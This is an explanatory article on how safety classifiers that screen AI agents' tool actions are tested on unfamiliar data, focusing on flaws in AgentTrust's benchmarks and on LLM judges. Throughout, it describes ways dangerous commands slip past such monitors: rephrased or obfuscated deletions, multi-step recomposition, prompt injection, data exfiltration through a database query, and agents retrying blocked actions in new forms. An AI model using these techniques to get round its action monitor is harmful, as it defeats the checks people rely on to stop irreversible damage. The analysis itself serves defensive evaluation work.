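# Out-of-distribution testing of safety classifiers for agent actions

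## What these classifiers decide, and what it means to test them on different data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running shell commands, querying databases, editing files and sending requests over the internet. A safety classifier for agent actions reads each operation before the agent executes it and decides whether to allow it. Developers use these classifiers because some actions, such as leaking a password, can't be undone, and because users who must approve every step soon click "approve" without reading. Such checks are now common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of the company's coding agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started with an automated check of this kind in place of the user's approval since 14 August 2026.

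Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a safety classifier handles actions that differ, in a stated way, from the ones its developers worked with. A classifier can score well on threats that look familiar and still allow the same threats when they are reworded or rearranged. Some of the research concerns related classifiers that read a user's prompt or an agent's written reasoning (its trace) instead of an action. The same testing methods apply to action classifiers, but the scores may not carry over, because a reworded prompt has to keep its meaning, whereas a reworded command has to keep its effect on the machine.

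### Actions and verdicts

An action is one operation that an agent is about to execute, together with its parameters. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a May 2026 paper about an open-source classifier of the same name, models an action as a record with seven fields. According to Yang's June 2026 paper on the classifier's second version, the verdict depends on four of them. The type is the channel through which the action takes effect, such as a shell command or a database query. The tool is the program within that channel. The content is the raw text that will run, and the parameters hold structured details such as a target path or a destination host.

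Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The folder `~/work/shop` holds the only copy of a web shop's source code, and `~/work/cache` holds temporary files that the build program can recreate. The agent proposes an action of the type "shell command", with the tool `bash`, the content `rm -rf ~/work/shop` and the path as a parameter. This command deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

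The classifier sits between the agent and the tool. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for Claude Code describes this process. An event fires before the tool call, and Claude Code passes the tool's name and input to a script, which can deny the call. If it does, Claude Code drops the call and tells the agent why.

The classifier outputs a verdict, and the number of possible verdicts varies by system. AgentTrust has four: allow lets the action run, warn lets it run but shows the operator a caution, review holds it until a person or a stronger check has decided, and block stops it from running. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has three: allowed, blocked as unrelated to the task, and blocked as unsafe.

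### Rules, trained models and judges

A rule set is a list of hand-written patterns, each with a fixed verdict. In AgentTrust's first version, as Yang describes it, each rule names the types of action it applies to and gives a regular expression (a formal text pattern), a risk level and a verdict. If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies, and if none match, the action is allowed by default. The *Hooks reference* includes a small example, a script that denies any call whose command contains the text `rm -rf`. In the worked example, the script blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command to delete what appears from its name to be a folder of temporary build files. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns of this sort as "guardrails against accidents".

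A trained model learns to reach a verdict from labelled examples. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on about three thousand generated demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Before an action runs, the model receives the user's request, the specifications of the available tools, the history of earlier actions with their results, and the candidate action. *ToolSafe* (2026) also trains a model to check individual tool calls, and distinguishes it from "guardrail agents", which work through a checklist inside a workflow built for one domain.

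An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give the safety verdict. The one in Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, and tool outputs, because they may contain text that an attacker has planted. The judge first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking, then reviews any flagged action again with written reasoning. It is prompted to consider an action's real-world impact and not to rely on the surface text alone.

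Many systems combine these approaches. AgentTrust has a rule set and an LLM judge, and Claude Code uses a fixed list to allow some harmless tools before its judge runs.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Take two classifiers and a test set of 100 dangerous and 100 benign actions, with invented counts:

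| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 98 | 70 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 2 | 30 |
| Benign actions let through | 70 | 98 |
| Benign actions flagged | 30 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 2% |
| False-negative rate | 2% | 30% |

Classifiers A and B are equally accurate, but A interrupts almost a third of ordinary work, while B allows almost a third of harmful actions. Zheng and colleagues call the first failing over-defence and the second under-defence, and they adjust their training to balance the two.

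A classifier with more than two verdicts needs a rule for which ones count as flags. AgentTrust counts any verdict other than allow on a benign action as a false positive. It counts allow or warn on a dangerous action as a false negative, since a warned action still runs. Its accuracy is stricter than either rate because the verdict must match the label exactly, so a dangerous action sent to review counts as an error in accuracy but not in the false-negative rate. Accuracy also covers actions whose correct verdict is warn, which neither rate includes.

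### One deletion in four forms

Rephrasing changes how a threat is written but keeps its effect. For example, `find ~/work/shop -delete` removes the same folder as `rm -rf ~/work/shop`, but the two commands share little text beyond the path. Recomposition builds the threat from a different combination of parts, within one action or across several. The agent could move the project into the cache folder and then clear the cache. Either step alone would be harmless, but together they delete the project. A benign twin is a harmless action that looks the same or nearly the same as a harmful one, such as clearing the cache when the project isn't in it.

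Two simple rules show how these variants affect a classifier. The broad rule stops any command that contains `rm -rf`, while the narrow rule stops `rm -rf` only when the project folder's path follows it.

| Action | Correct label | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `rm -rf ~/work/shop` | dangerous | stops it | stops it |
| Rephrasing: `find ~/work/shop -delete` | dangerous | lets it through | lets it through |
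| Recomposition: `mv ~/work/shop ~/work/cache/`, then `rm -rf ~/work/cache` | dangerous | stops the second step | lets both steps through |
| Benign twin: `rm -rf ~/work/cache` | benign | stops it | lets it through |

The narrow rule gets a perfect score on a test set made of the first and last rows, but it gets both middle rows wrong. The broad rule stops the recomposed deletion, but it doesn't distinguish it from routine cache clearing, which it would also stop.

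Developers have tried to counter recomposition by broadening what the classifier examines. The first version of AgentTrust keeps a history of each session and looks for ordered chains of steps that each pass as harmless alone, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Anthropic instructs its judge to treat commands joined by `&&` as one action and, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, to evaluate the script's contents.

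Twins keep a classifier from scoring well on a test by flagging every action that looks risky. If every deletion in a test set is dangerous, a classifier that flags all deletions looks flawless. Yang therefore paired `rm -rf /`, which wipes a whole file system, with `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which removes downloaded packages. Zheng and colleagues generate safe and unsafe continuations from the same starting point, and add harmless uses of the same tools so that their model does not treat a tool's presence as a sign of danger.

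Some twins are identical strings. An engineer debugging a server and a thief collecting passwords can both run `kubectl get secret`, and Yang points out that no function of that string can separate them. The June paper concludes from such pairs that rules cannot, by construction, handle these threats. The argument is sound for identical strings, but it also applies to every classifier that reads only the string, including a language model. It is weaker for other pairs in the same paper. An upload to the team's monitoring server and an upload to an attacker's server differ in the host name, which a rule can match. Yang replies that an attacker may go through an approved host. That may well be true, but the question then becomes what information the classifier can read, rather than whether it is a rule or a model.

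### What "different data" means

Development data is everything that developers use to write rules, train a model, choose a prompt or set a threshold. The term is broader than "training data" because it also covers, for example, the cases developers use to word the prompt for an LLM judge, which need not be trained on labelled actions. An in-distribution test uses unseen items from the same sources as the development data, or items made in the same way. An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ from the development data in a stated way. Anyone building an out-of-distribution test should also check for overlap with the development data, have a second annotator label the items blind, and report the annotators' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

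The standard account of such differences comes from statistics. Write x for what the classifier reads and y for the correct label, dangerous or benign. The data then follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each pairing of input and label, and *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, defines dataset shift as any change in that distribution. It factors in two ways:

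P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes while its partner stays fixed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the rule P(y|x) that links inputs to labels stays the same. Rephrasing a command can cause this. If the development data contained only deletions by `rm`, then `find ~/work/shop -delete` is new to the classifier, although it is just as dangerous. *Shift Happens* notes that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for every possible input, which no real classifier does for shell commands.

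A label shift changes the mix P(y) and leaves the look of each class, P(x|y), as it was. Move classifiers A and B from their balanced test set to 10,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous. With π for the dangerous share,

accuracy = (1 − π)(1 − false-positive rate) + π(1 − false-negative rate).

Neither error rate changes, because each is calculated within a single class. But A's accuracy falls from 84% to about 70%, while B's rises to about 98%. A now raises 2,970 false alarms and stops 98 dangerous actions, while B raises 198 and stops 70. A classifier that allowed everything would reach 99% accuracy, so an accuracy figure is not very informative without the proportions of safe and dangerous actions in the data.

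In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now deserves a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and labels. Concept shift is common for agents. `rm -rf ~/work/shop` would have been correct if the user had asked to delete the web shop. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) note that deleting email may or may not be fine, depending on the content, the goal and the kind of account. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a payment that is proper under one task but theft when the task was to summarise an inbox. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines security as a relation between an action and its context, so an action alone is neither secure nor insecure.

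The kind of shift therefore depends on what x includes. In the recomposed deletion, the second step is `rm -rf ~/work/cache`, the same command as in the benign twin. If a classifier reads only the current command, an input that used to be harmless is now sometimes dangerous. This is a concept shift, and better analysis of the command text can't tell the two cases apart. A classifier that also reads the history sees a new input, "moved the project here, then cleared the folder", so the shift is a covariate shift and the classifier could still get it right. Real test sets usually change several things at once, such as the wording and the share of attacks, so you can't tell from a lower score alone which change caused it.

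### Who picks the wording

Many classifiers face distribution shift that nobody causes on purpose, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers change their habits. With agent actions, an adversary can cause the shift deliberately. Yang assumes an adversary who controls the content of actions, typically through indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, a file or a tool's output steer the agent. Such an adversary can choose the surface form of an action independently of its effect. An in-distribution score is an average over P(x, y), but the adversary has no reason to draw from P(x, y) and needs only one phrasing that gets past the classifier.

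The wording of an action can also change without an attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action, and two of them, overeager help and honest mistakes, involve no ill will. An agent trying to free disk space may well try `find` if `rm` is blocked. Blocking can encourage such changes. In *OSGuard*, the guardrail returns its objection to the agent, which then proposes a revised action from the same state. Claude Code's judge does much the same, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. Until it stops the agent, after three denials in a row or twenty in total, each denial can lead to a new variant of the refused action.

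## AgentTrust's first benchmarks: a held-out set whose failures were patched

Yang tested the first version of AgentTrust on two sets of actions. Yang is the only author of the May 2026 preprint, so the same person wrote the rules and built both tests.

The first set has 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six categories: file operations, network access, code execution, exposed credentials, data theft and system configuration. Each scenario consists of one action, the verdict Yang considers correct and a risk level. Yang labelled 133 of them allow, 38 warn and 129 block. The rules got 95.0% of the verdicts right, which is the first result in the preprint's abstract. But Yang had used the same scenarios to develop the rules. In the June paper, Yang calls the set a tuning corpus and bases no headline claim on it.

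Yang wrote the second set, of 630 scenarios, after freezing the rule set at version 0.4.0. It starts with 30 obfuscated commands designed to defeat pattern matching. Four larger batches follow, drawn from developers' work with package managers, containers, cloud services and less common languages such as Kotlin and Zig. The labels are 188 allow, 98 warn and 344 block. Dangerous actions make up more than half the set, far more than in real use, because Yang wanted to stress-test the blocking rules. AgentTrust scored 96.7%.

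Freezing the rules before creating the scenarios is the right order, since nobody can tailor a rule to a scenario that doesn't exist yet. However, when one of the new scenarios exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this in the abstract, describing the 96.7% as the result of a patched rule set and not as a zero-shot score, which would be a score on items that played no part in development. But Yang gives neither the score before patching nor the number of patches. Readers can't work out the number of patches from the rule counts either, because Yang counts 170 rules in both version 0.4.0, the frozen one, and version 0.5.0, the one behind the published scores.

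### What patching does to a score

Suppose the frozen rules get a share a of the verdicts right, and the developer then patches a share p of the failures. If each patch corrects its own scenario and changes nothing else, the reported accuracy is

a + p(1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and p = 0.8, this comes to 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96. A classifier that got one action in five wrong now appears to get one in 25 wrong. Both inputs are invented because no pre-patch score is available.

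The formula also works backwards. An accuracy of 96.7% on 630 scenarios leaves 21 errors, so there were 21/(1 − p) failures before patching. The patched shares in this table are again invented:

| Share of failures patched | Failures before patching | Accuracy before patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 96.7% |
| 50% | 42 | 93.3% |
| 80% | 105 | 83.3% |
| 90% | 210 | 66.7% |

The published figure is consistent with every row. It depends both on how many failures Yang chose to patch and on how accurately the rules classified unfamiliar actions.

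Users install the patched rules, so the accuracy of the frozen ones may be out of date. The patched rules may well do better than the frozen ones on new actions. For example, a rule that stops every `find` command with the option `-delete` protects many folders besides the one in the scenario that prompted it. But the 630 scenarios can't show how much better the patched rules do, because a rule that matches only `find ~/work/shop -delete` would raise the reported score by just as much as the general rule. Distinguishing the two would require scenarios that Yang hadn't seen when writing the patches.

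### Learning from failures without spoiling the test

The simplest remedy would have been to record the score before writing the first patch. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) froze a set of hand-written rules before writing the held-out tests. Their checker looks for information lost when software translates a conversation from one AI provider's format to another's. On those tests, it found 95 of 125 planted faults (76%) and raised two false alarms on 100 permitted changes. The 76% involves no unknown p, but the task is too different from checking agent actions for it to suggest what AgentTrust's frozen rules would have scored.

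A developer who wants to learn from the failures can split the new data in two, write patches from the errors in one part and measure the score on the other. That score would show how well the patches work on unseen actions, a measurement that is missing for AgentTrust's patches. Developers can also write patches from data outside the test set, which keeps all the test items available for scoring. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guardrail at Uber that checks users' messages and an agent's replies, but not the agent's actions. After deployment it runs in shadow mode, observing real traffic without blocking anything, and the developers extend its list of permitted requests to cover legitimate ones that the first version missed.

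Developers can also keep individual failures hidden. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program coordinates repeated revisions of an agent's prompt. After each round, it extracts only the overall pass rate on the test cases and never reads the individual failures, so nobody can patch them one by one. But a developer who keeps the revision with the highest pass rate is still using the test set to choose between revisions. With only four to eight test cases, as in this protocol, a revision could easily score best by chance.

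*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) has some evidence on how much repeated use of a test set matters when nobody patches anything. It tested six systems that answer business questions from a database, and five scored lower on a fresh test set than on a validation set that the developers had used repeatedly. The main agent's score fell by 0.200, but the developers had also removed a contaminated word list from that agent before the test. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model that they hadn't changed fell by 0.175, so the fresh questions may have been harder. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of reuse.

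### Rules that recognise evil.com

People who write test scenarios tend to name the attacker's server something like `evil.com` or `attacker.com`, and AgentTrust has four rules that match these names. Real attackers have little reason to use such names, so the rules help on the benchmark and hardly anywhere else. Yang keeps the rules in a separate file that the benchmark program loads but a normal installation doesn't. The rules raise accuracy on the 300 scenarios from 95.0% to 97.0%, a difference of six scenarios.

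They also help to explain why the preprint has two scores for the 630 scenarios. The abstract gives 96.7%, but a comparison with other classifiers gives 95.4% for the same rules on the same scenarios, which is eight fewer correct verdicts. In the June paper, Yang reran the test without the four rules and with the session history cleared before every scenario, and got 95.4%. Yang attributes the gap to these two changes but doesn't say how many of the eight scenarios each change accounts for. AgentTrust's multi-step detector looks back at earlier actions, so if the history isn't cleared, the verdict on one scenario can depend on unrelated scenarios run before it.

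On this account, the abstract pairs a score without the four rules (95.0% on the 300) with a score that includes them (96.7% on the 630), which makes AgentTrust seem to do better on new scenarios than on its development scenarios. The like-for-like scores are 95.0% and 95.4% without the rules, or 97.0% and 96.7% with them. For the 630, 95.4% is the better figure to quote. It also fits the per-label accuracies Yang reports (about 99% on allow, 96% on warn and 93% on block), which average out at 95.3%. Either way, there's almost no drop from the development data to the new data. This pattern would appear if the rules generalised extremely well, or if the failures were patched.

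The scenarios still contain `evil.com` when the four rules are left out. A language model may well treat that name as a sign of danger, so the scores of LLM judges on these sets could also be somewhat inflated.

The comparison with such judges is lopsided because only the rules were patched for these scenarios. Yang prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to judge the same 630 actions without any tuning, and it got 85.1% right against 95.4% for the rules. But DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer attacks, which contradicts Yang's conclusion that AgentTrust is ahead on every measure. Its false-negative rate was 1.7%, or about 6 missed attacks, against 6.4%, or about 22, for the rules. The rules raised about 4 false alarms and DeepSeek-V3 about 6, so the untuned model made about 12 errors of these two kinds and the patched rules about 26.

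DeepSeek-V3 is less accurate because of about 80 other errors. These must be actions labelled warn that it gave a different verdict, or dangerous actions labelled block that it sent to review. The rules lead by ten points largely because they match Yang's boundary between warn and block.

### Five versions on one benchmark

Yang also ran five successive versions of AgentTrust on the 300 scenarios, with the labels held constant:

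| Version | Number of rules | Accuracy on the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 22 | 44.3% |
| 0.3.0 | 68 | 94.0% |
| 0.3.1 | 86 | 97.7% |
| 0.4.0 | 170 | 97.0% |
| 0.5.0 | 170 | 97.0% |

(The scores for the last two versions include the four rules for invented domains. Earlier versions had no separate file for such rules.)

Version 0.2.0, which had 22 rules, scored 44.3%. A classifier that allowed every action would score the same, since 133 of the 300 labels are allow. Version 0.2.0 may have reached that score in some other way, but by this measure its rules were no better than allowing everything. Adding 46 rules raised the score to 94.0%. Yang was developing the rules on these scenarios, so the increase shows that a few dozen patterns can fit 300 known actions, but not how well they would do on others.

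Between versions 0.3.1 and 0.4.0, Yang nearly doubled the number of rules and added a step that undoes obfuscation, but the score fell by two scenarios. Yang nevertheless lists this expansion among the main sources of the overall gain. It seems more likely that the benchmark had little room left to show an improvement, since version 0.3.1 already got all but seven scenarios right, than that the 84 new rules were useless.

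A version history on the 630 would have been much more useful, because its entry for version 0.4.0 would be the missing pre-patch score. Someone may still be able to get that score. The code is public, and Yang lists the commands for retrieving each old version and running it on the 300. Anyone could run version 0.4.0 on the 630 in much the same way, if the published release is the frozen rule set.

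### What each test set can detect

In an ablation, a researcher switches off one component of a system and repeats the test. Yang did this with three components of AgentTrust, without the rules for invented domains:

| Component switched off | Accuracy on the 300 | False-negative rate on the 300 | Accuracy on the 630 | False-negative rate on the 630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 5.4% | 95.4% | 6.4% |
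| Deobfuscation | 95.0% | 5.4% | 90.3% | 15.7% |
| Multi-step detector | 95.0% | 5.4% | 95.4% | 6.4% |
| Suggestions of safer commands | 95.0% | 5.4% | 95.4% | 6.4% |

The deobfuscation step rewrites a command into plainer forms, and AgentTrust then applies its rules to every form. For example, a shell treats `'r''m' -rf /` as `rm -rf /`, but a pattern that requires the letters `rm` to be adjacent will miss the first version. The step joins the quoted pieces, and eight similar rewrites handle things such as variables and encoded characters.

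Without this step, AgentTrust misses about 54 of the 344 dangerous actions in the set of 630, instead of 22. Removing it changes nothing on the set of 300. That set contains few obfuscated commands, and the step fails on some of them. Yang traces four of the nine wrong verdicts there (in the run with the rules for invented domains) to nested obfuscation that the step only partly undoes. A developer who tested only on the 300 scenarios could reasonably have deleted the step, which Yang calls AgentTrust's most valuable component.

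This ablation is the best evidence that the second set was worth building, but it supports less than Yang claims. Yang credits the step with all of the roughly 93% accuracy on obfuscated scenarios. There are about 95 of these by Yang's total (the counts for the separate batches add up to 120), so about 88 get the right verdict. Yet switching off the step reduces the number of correct verdicts across the whole set by only 32. AgentTrust must therefore get most of the obfuscated scenarios right without the step, presumably because a rule matches some other part of the text. Also, if Yang patched the rules with the step running, there was no need to write rules for obfuscated attacks that the step already exposed. The ablation would then measure how much this patched rule set relies on the step, and a rule set developed without the step might have lost less.

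Obfuscation is only one way to rephrase a threat, and AgentTrust's results on it are uneven. It catches all 30 commands that Yang designed to defeat pattern matching but still misses four obfuscated commands in the older set. Patches aimed at the 30 would explain the difference, although those commands may also be easier.

The other two components make no difference on either set. AgentTrust suggests safer commands only after reaching a verdict, so the suggestions can't change it, and a change in that row would have pointed to a mistake in the experiment. The multi-step detector can change verdicts, but only when several actions in a session form a pattern. Every scenario in both sets is a single action, and Yang cleared the history between them, so there were no patterns to detect. Yang found this result the most surprising of the three and rightly attributes it to the test. The 930 scenarios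 can't establish how well the detector works, only that it adds about 1.6 milliseconds to each check.

### Marking one's own work

Yang recognises that a benchmark by the developer of a classifier tends to encode that classifier's strengths, and offers three safeguards.

The separate file for the four `evil.com` rules is the most concrete safeguard. It keeps them out of normal installations and allowed Yang to measure their exact effect on the 300 scenarios. But Yang developed the other 170 rules with the same scenarios in view, and a rule can overfit a benchmark without naming an invented domain. The safeguard also fails if the abstract reports the wrong score, as seems to have happened with the 96.7%.

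Yang has also published the scenarios, the labels and the programs that run them, and invites others to dispute the labels or write their own scenarios. This makes an independent check possible but doesn't replace one. Yang labelled the 300 scenarios alone, following a written rubric, and the preprint doesn't report anyone else reviewing the labels. The release omits the results for individual scenarios from the published runs, so outsiders have to rerun the tests to see which scenarios failed. They can also use the release to look for the missing pre-patch score.

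The remaining safeguard is the 630-scenario set, which Yang calls independent. It covers tools that the 300-scenario set leaves out, and Yang froze the rules before writing it. But Yang knew the rules when writing the scenarios, and after the patches the rules were no longer independent of the scenarios. The June paper is inconsistent on this point. Yang describes the 630 as "held back from tuning" and unseen while authoring the rules, but confirms a few paragraphs later that the score comes from the patched rule set. Yang also classes the 630 as an in-distribution test, because it shares the first set's threat categories, and uses a new corpus of 189 actions to test the rules outside that distribution.

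## AgentTrust's external corpus: from 95% accuracy to 48%

Yang describes the new corpus of 189 actions as realistic, independent of the rule set, and different from the earlier scenarios in wording and composition. Yang doesn't say who wrote the actions or from what material. An outside annotator relabelled them blind, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Yang also reports a check for overlap with version 1. The rules got 48.1% of the verdicts right on this corpus, compared with 95.4% on the 630 scenarios.

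The corpus has eight categories: file-system settings, outgoing network traffic, cloud permissions and secrets, build and deployment pipelines, software packages, monitoring, databases, and ways of keeping access to a machine through the shell. Each category mixes harmless actions with harmful ones that look similar.

In one of Yang's examples of these twins, both actions are database queries. The first begins with `SELECT` and fetches up to 100 rows to answer a user's question. The second, `COPY (SELECT * FROM users) TO PROGRAM 'curl ...'`, passes the whole table of users to a program that sends it to another computer. In a pair from the package category, one action installs a widely used library and the other installs a lookalike, with a slightly misspelt name, that runs an attacker's code during installation.

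### Rules and judges on the new actions

Yang tested the version 1 rules, without the four rules for invented domains, and five LLM judges given the same prompt. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were models from spring 2026, and later ones may well score differently. The fifth judge, DeepSeek, was from the model family that version 1 used, and Yang included it as a deliberately weak baseline.

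| Classifier | Accuracy, 630 | False positives, 630 | False negatives, 630 | Accuracy, 189 | False positives, 189 | False negatives, 189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 19.7% | 1.7% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
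| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

On the external corpus, the rules made more errors of both kinds, missing more than half of the dangerous actions and flagging more than a fifth of the benign ones. An operator can have AgentTrust send unmatched actions to review instead of allowing them, but this stricter default would replace many of the misses with false alarms.

The three strongest judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang refers several times to four judges in this range, but Haiku 4.5 scored 75.7%. LLM judges can evidently do badly on new data too. DeepSeek had flagged only 1.6% of the benign actions in the 630, but on the external corpus it flagged a larger share of them than the rules did.

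On the 189 actions, Haiku 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed 11.5% of the attacks, while the three larger models missed between 1.1% and 4.6%. These results suggest the opposite of another of Yang's conclusions, that a more capable judge raises fewer false alarms but doesn't catch more attacks. Yang reasons that even the smallest model catches the attacks that the rules miss.

It's also unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for the judges. Yang developed and patched the rules on the earlier sets, but nobody tuned the general models on them in the same way, so for the judges the 189 actions may be no more unfamiliar than the 630. GPT-5.5 even did better on the new corpus. The judges' scores are still a useful check on the corpus's difficulty. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 lost only about six points, while the rules lost 47, so the new actions can't be so obscure, or their labels so arbitrary,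 that no classifier could do well.

### The counts behind the percentages

Yang publishes percentages for this corpus but no label counts. The only whole numbers that fit all the error rates are 58 actions labelled allow and 87 labelled block. The remaining 44 are presumably labelled warn, since Yang doesn't use review as a correct answer in the earlier sets. The counts in the next table are also calculated from the percentages.

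| Classifier | Correct verdicts | False alarms (of 58) | Misses (of 87) | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 91 | 13 | 46 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 161 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 143 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 132 | 18 | 5 | 34 |

The last column covers warn actions given another verdict and dangerous actions sent to review. Most of the strong judges' errors are of this kind and matter less in practice than a missed attack, so accuracy understates the judges' lead over the rules. If we leave out these errors and the warn actions, 145 actions remain. The rules made 59 errors on them and Sonnet 4.6 made two.

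A classifier that always answered "block" would get 87 of the 189 verdicts right, or 46.0%, only four fewer than the rules. But it would stop all legitimate work along with every attack, while the rules let through 45 of the 58 benign actions and 46 attacks.

These counts also help explain why combining the rules with a judge did worse than using the best judges alone. On the earlier sets, Yang got good results from a hybrid in which the judge could make the rules' verdict more severe, but only if its stated confidence was high enough. The best hybrid scored 98.3% on the 630. On the 189 actions, this kind of hybrid reached only about 78%. Because the judge could only increase severity, it couldn't correct any of the rules' 13 false alarms.

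Yang's solution is to give priority to the rules on familiar data and to the judge on unfamiliar data. That works in an experiment, where the researcher knows which set each action comes from. An operator would need some way to recognise unfamiliar actions as they arrive, and Yang doesn't test one.

### How precise are scores from 189 actions?

A score from a small test depends partly on which actions happen to be in it. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, and the method behind it should produce ranges that contain the true rate 95% of the time. The usual formula is

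p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which concerns averages over large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it by simulating benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set themselves. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

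The formula fails completely at 0% and 100%. For Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate, p is 0, so the interval has no width and the rate looks certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 41–55% for the rules, which got 91 of 189 verdicts right, 79–90% for Opus 4.8, 78–89% for Sonnet 4.6 and 78–88% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the rules and the strong judges is much too large to be chance, but the corpus can't show which of the three judges is best.

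When p is 0, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 58 benign actions is 3.84/61.84, or 6.2%. So Sonnet 4.6 might raise a false alarm on about one benign action in 16 and still, by chance, have raised none here. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 benign actions a day would face about 60 needless interruptions. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 380 benign actions without a false alarm.

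The same caution applies to Yang's safety guarantee that the system never blocks a benign action, at worst giving it a warning or sending it to review. Yang supports this with a simulation of 45,000 actions in which no benign action was blocked. But the simulation replays recorded verdicts, apparently from the 189-action corpus, so it would contain at most 58 different benign actions, and repeating them hundreds of times doesn't strengthen the evidence.

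These intervals also assume that the items are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks in which several questions concern the same passage of text, and found that intervals ignoring the grouping were unreliable. Security tests can have the same problem. If five dangerous queries in a corpus are variants of one command, a single missing rule causes five misses, and the test provides less information about the miss rate than its size suggests. Twins can have the opposite effect on accuracy. A rule that can't tell twins apart gives both the same verdict and gets at most one right, so its score on such pairs can't exceed 50%, whichever pairs are in the corpus.

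### An attempt to repair the rules

Yang divides threats into lexical and semantic ones. A lexical threat contains a fixed piece of text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as `rm -rf /` or a setting that makes a cloud folder public. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action, and the right verdict depends on where the data go, what they contain, how much the action covers or why the agent is taking it. Yang argues that rules can identify lexical threats but not semantic ones, however many rules a developer writes.

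To test this, Yang used separate "external dev sets" to write an additional pack of rules for cloud services, Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) and build pipelines. Yang then ran the pack on the 189 actions, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 56.1%. The table shows the number of correct verdicts in each category, again reconstructed from percentages, and how Yang classified the category.

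| Category | Type, according to Yang | Actions | Rules | Rules with the pack | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell persistence | lexical | 22 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| File-system settings | mixed | 24 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Outgoing network traffic | semantic | 23 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | mixed | 20 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Build and deployment pipelines | semantic | 25 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
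| Software packages | semantic | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Monitoring | semantic | 27 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Databases | semantic | 28 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | | 189 | 91 | 106 | 161 |

Yang calls this a negative proof because the pack "moves the semantic categories by 0pp" (percentage points). That is true of databases, monitoring and packages, but the rules gained three correct verdicts each in network traffic and build pipelines, which Yang's table also classes as semantic.

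The pack cut the misses from 46 to 29 without adding to the 13 false alarms. These must be the same 13 benign actions as before, because AgentTrust applies the most severe verdict among the rules that match, so an added rule can't withdraw an existing flag. Yang argues that any pattern that catches a semantic attack will also flag its benign twin. If that were true of the network and pipeline attacks, the gains there should have come with new false alarms, unless all those gains came from actions whose correct verdict is warn.

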